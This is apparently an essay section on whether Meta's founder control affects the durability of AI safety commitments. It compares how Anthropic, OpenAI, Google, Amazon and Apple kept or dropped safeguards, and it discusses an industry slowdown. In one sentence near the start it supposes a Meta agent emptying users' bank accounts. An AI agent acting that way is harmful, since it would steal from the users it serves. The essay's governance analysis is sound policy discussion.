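A chief executive whom nobody can dismiss can stop a dangerous product as soon as he learns of the danger, but he can drop a safeguard just as quickly. Directors who meet quarterly slow both decisions, and how much the delay helps depends on whether Meta can undo what he decides.

If the Muse agent started emptying its users' bank accounts, waiting two weeks for a board meeting would allow two more weeks of theft. But the same delay would do Meta very little harm if Zuckerberg decided to publish the weights of Muse Wonder, which the testing company Vals ranks first on cybersecurity tasks, according to Forlini. It would also give somebody a last chance to object. A careful board would therefore let any senior manager halt a model, but would require its own consent before Meta published weights or weakened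 the framework.

Meta could adopt that rule without changing anybody's votes. Equal votes would make it last, provided that directors wanted it in the first place.

### Did other owners keep their promises better?

If dispersed ownership made safety policy steadier, laboratories without a controlling founder should have kept their pledges longer than Meta did. They did not.

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic's policy had required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so independent directors presumably agreed to this one. In April 2025, OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without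 comparable ones, and promised to announce any such change publicly. Both companies gave competition as a reason, and their directors could not control competitors any more than Zuckerberg can.

In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. This is a less clear example, because Google's founders still control the votes.

Facial recognition is a better test of widely held companies. In 2019 civil-rights groups wanted Amazon to stop selling its face-matching software to the police, but a shareholder proposal to restrict such sales won only about 2% of the vote. Police officers killed George Floyd in Minneapolis on 25 May 2020. IBM left the business on 8 June, Amazon suspended sales to the police for a year on 10 June, and Microsoft said on 11 June that it would not sell to them until Congress passed a law regulating the technology. Amazon later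 extended its ban indefinitely.

All three companies were widely held, and they changed course within four days of one another. Amazon's managers gave up sales that its shareholders had voted to keep. This is good evidence that a company without a controlling founder can move quickly towards caution. But it took a national protest movement aimed at a product that people could easily understand, and no such movement has formed about model weights.

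Widely held companies also drop planned safeguards. In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check photos for known images of child abuse as users uploaded them to its cloud service. It postponed the plan a month later, after privacy campaigners objected, and cancelled it in December 2022. Many security experts thought that was the right decision. The sixteen months Apple took suggest more deliberation than Meta's turn from open models, though the two decisions have little in common.

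### What investors would have noticed

Outside investors follow revenue closely and almost entirely ignore safety documents. Meta published its new framework seven weeks before the May 2026 annual meeting. That was too late to file a shareholder proposal about it, but shareholders could still have asked about the change at the meeting. The press reported only questions about money and products.

| Reversal | Outside investors | A widely held Meta |
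|---|---|---|
| Shelving Behemoth, 2025 | Indifferent | The same |
| Private, paid models, from late 2025 | Pleased | The same, perhaps sooner |
| New safety framework, April 2026 | Unaware | Much the same; a strong board might have kept "stop" |
| Delay of the Muse agent, 2026 | Impatient, if they had known | A shorter delay |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Divided | Perhaps a two-in-five chance of refusal by an independent board |

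The entries for the framework and the agent are guesses about people's views, since no one asked them. The entry for paid models is better supported because investors could see the product and the prices.

Zuckerberg's refusal to join a slowdown is not a reversal, but he was freer to refuse than most chief executives. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for laboratories to coordinate the pace of their work. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported him, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, did not. Voting control predicts very little here, because Nadella and Huang both ran widely held companies and took opposite sides, as did Musk and Zuckerberg, who both control theirs.

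Each man's business may be a better predictor of his views. Huang sold chips to everybody, and Zuckerberg had only just caught up. In August he wrote that any policy delaying American models by even a month could seriously damage the country's lead, according to Punto Informatico. In October he told the *Financial Times* that AI could be "engineered with normal guardrails" and declined to estimate the risk of catastrophe, NDTV Profit's *Meta AI* reports.

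A hired chief executive with Meta's spending commitments would have had the same commercial reasons to refuse. Directors might still have disliked being the most prominent holdout, particularly after the summer's accidents. There is perhaps a one-in-four chance that a widely held Meta would have publicly backed the slowdown. Even that chance matters because, as Forlini explains, a joint slowdown is only as strong as its least willing member. If one leading laboratory keeps going, the others must speed up or fall behind. Chinese laboratories would also have had to agree.
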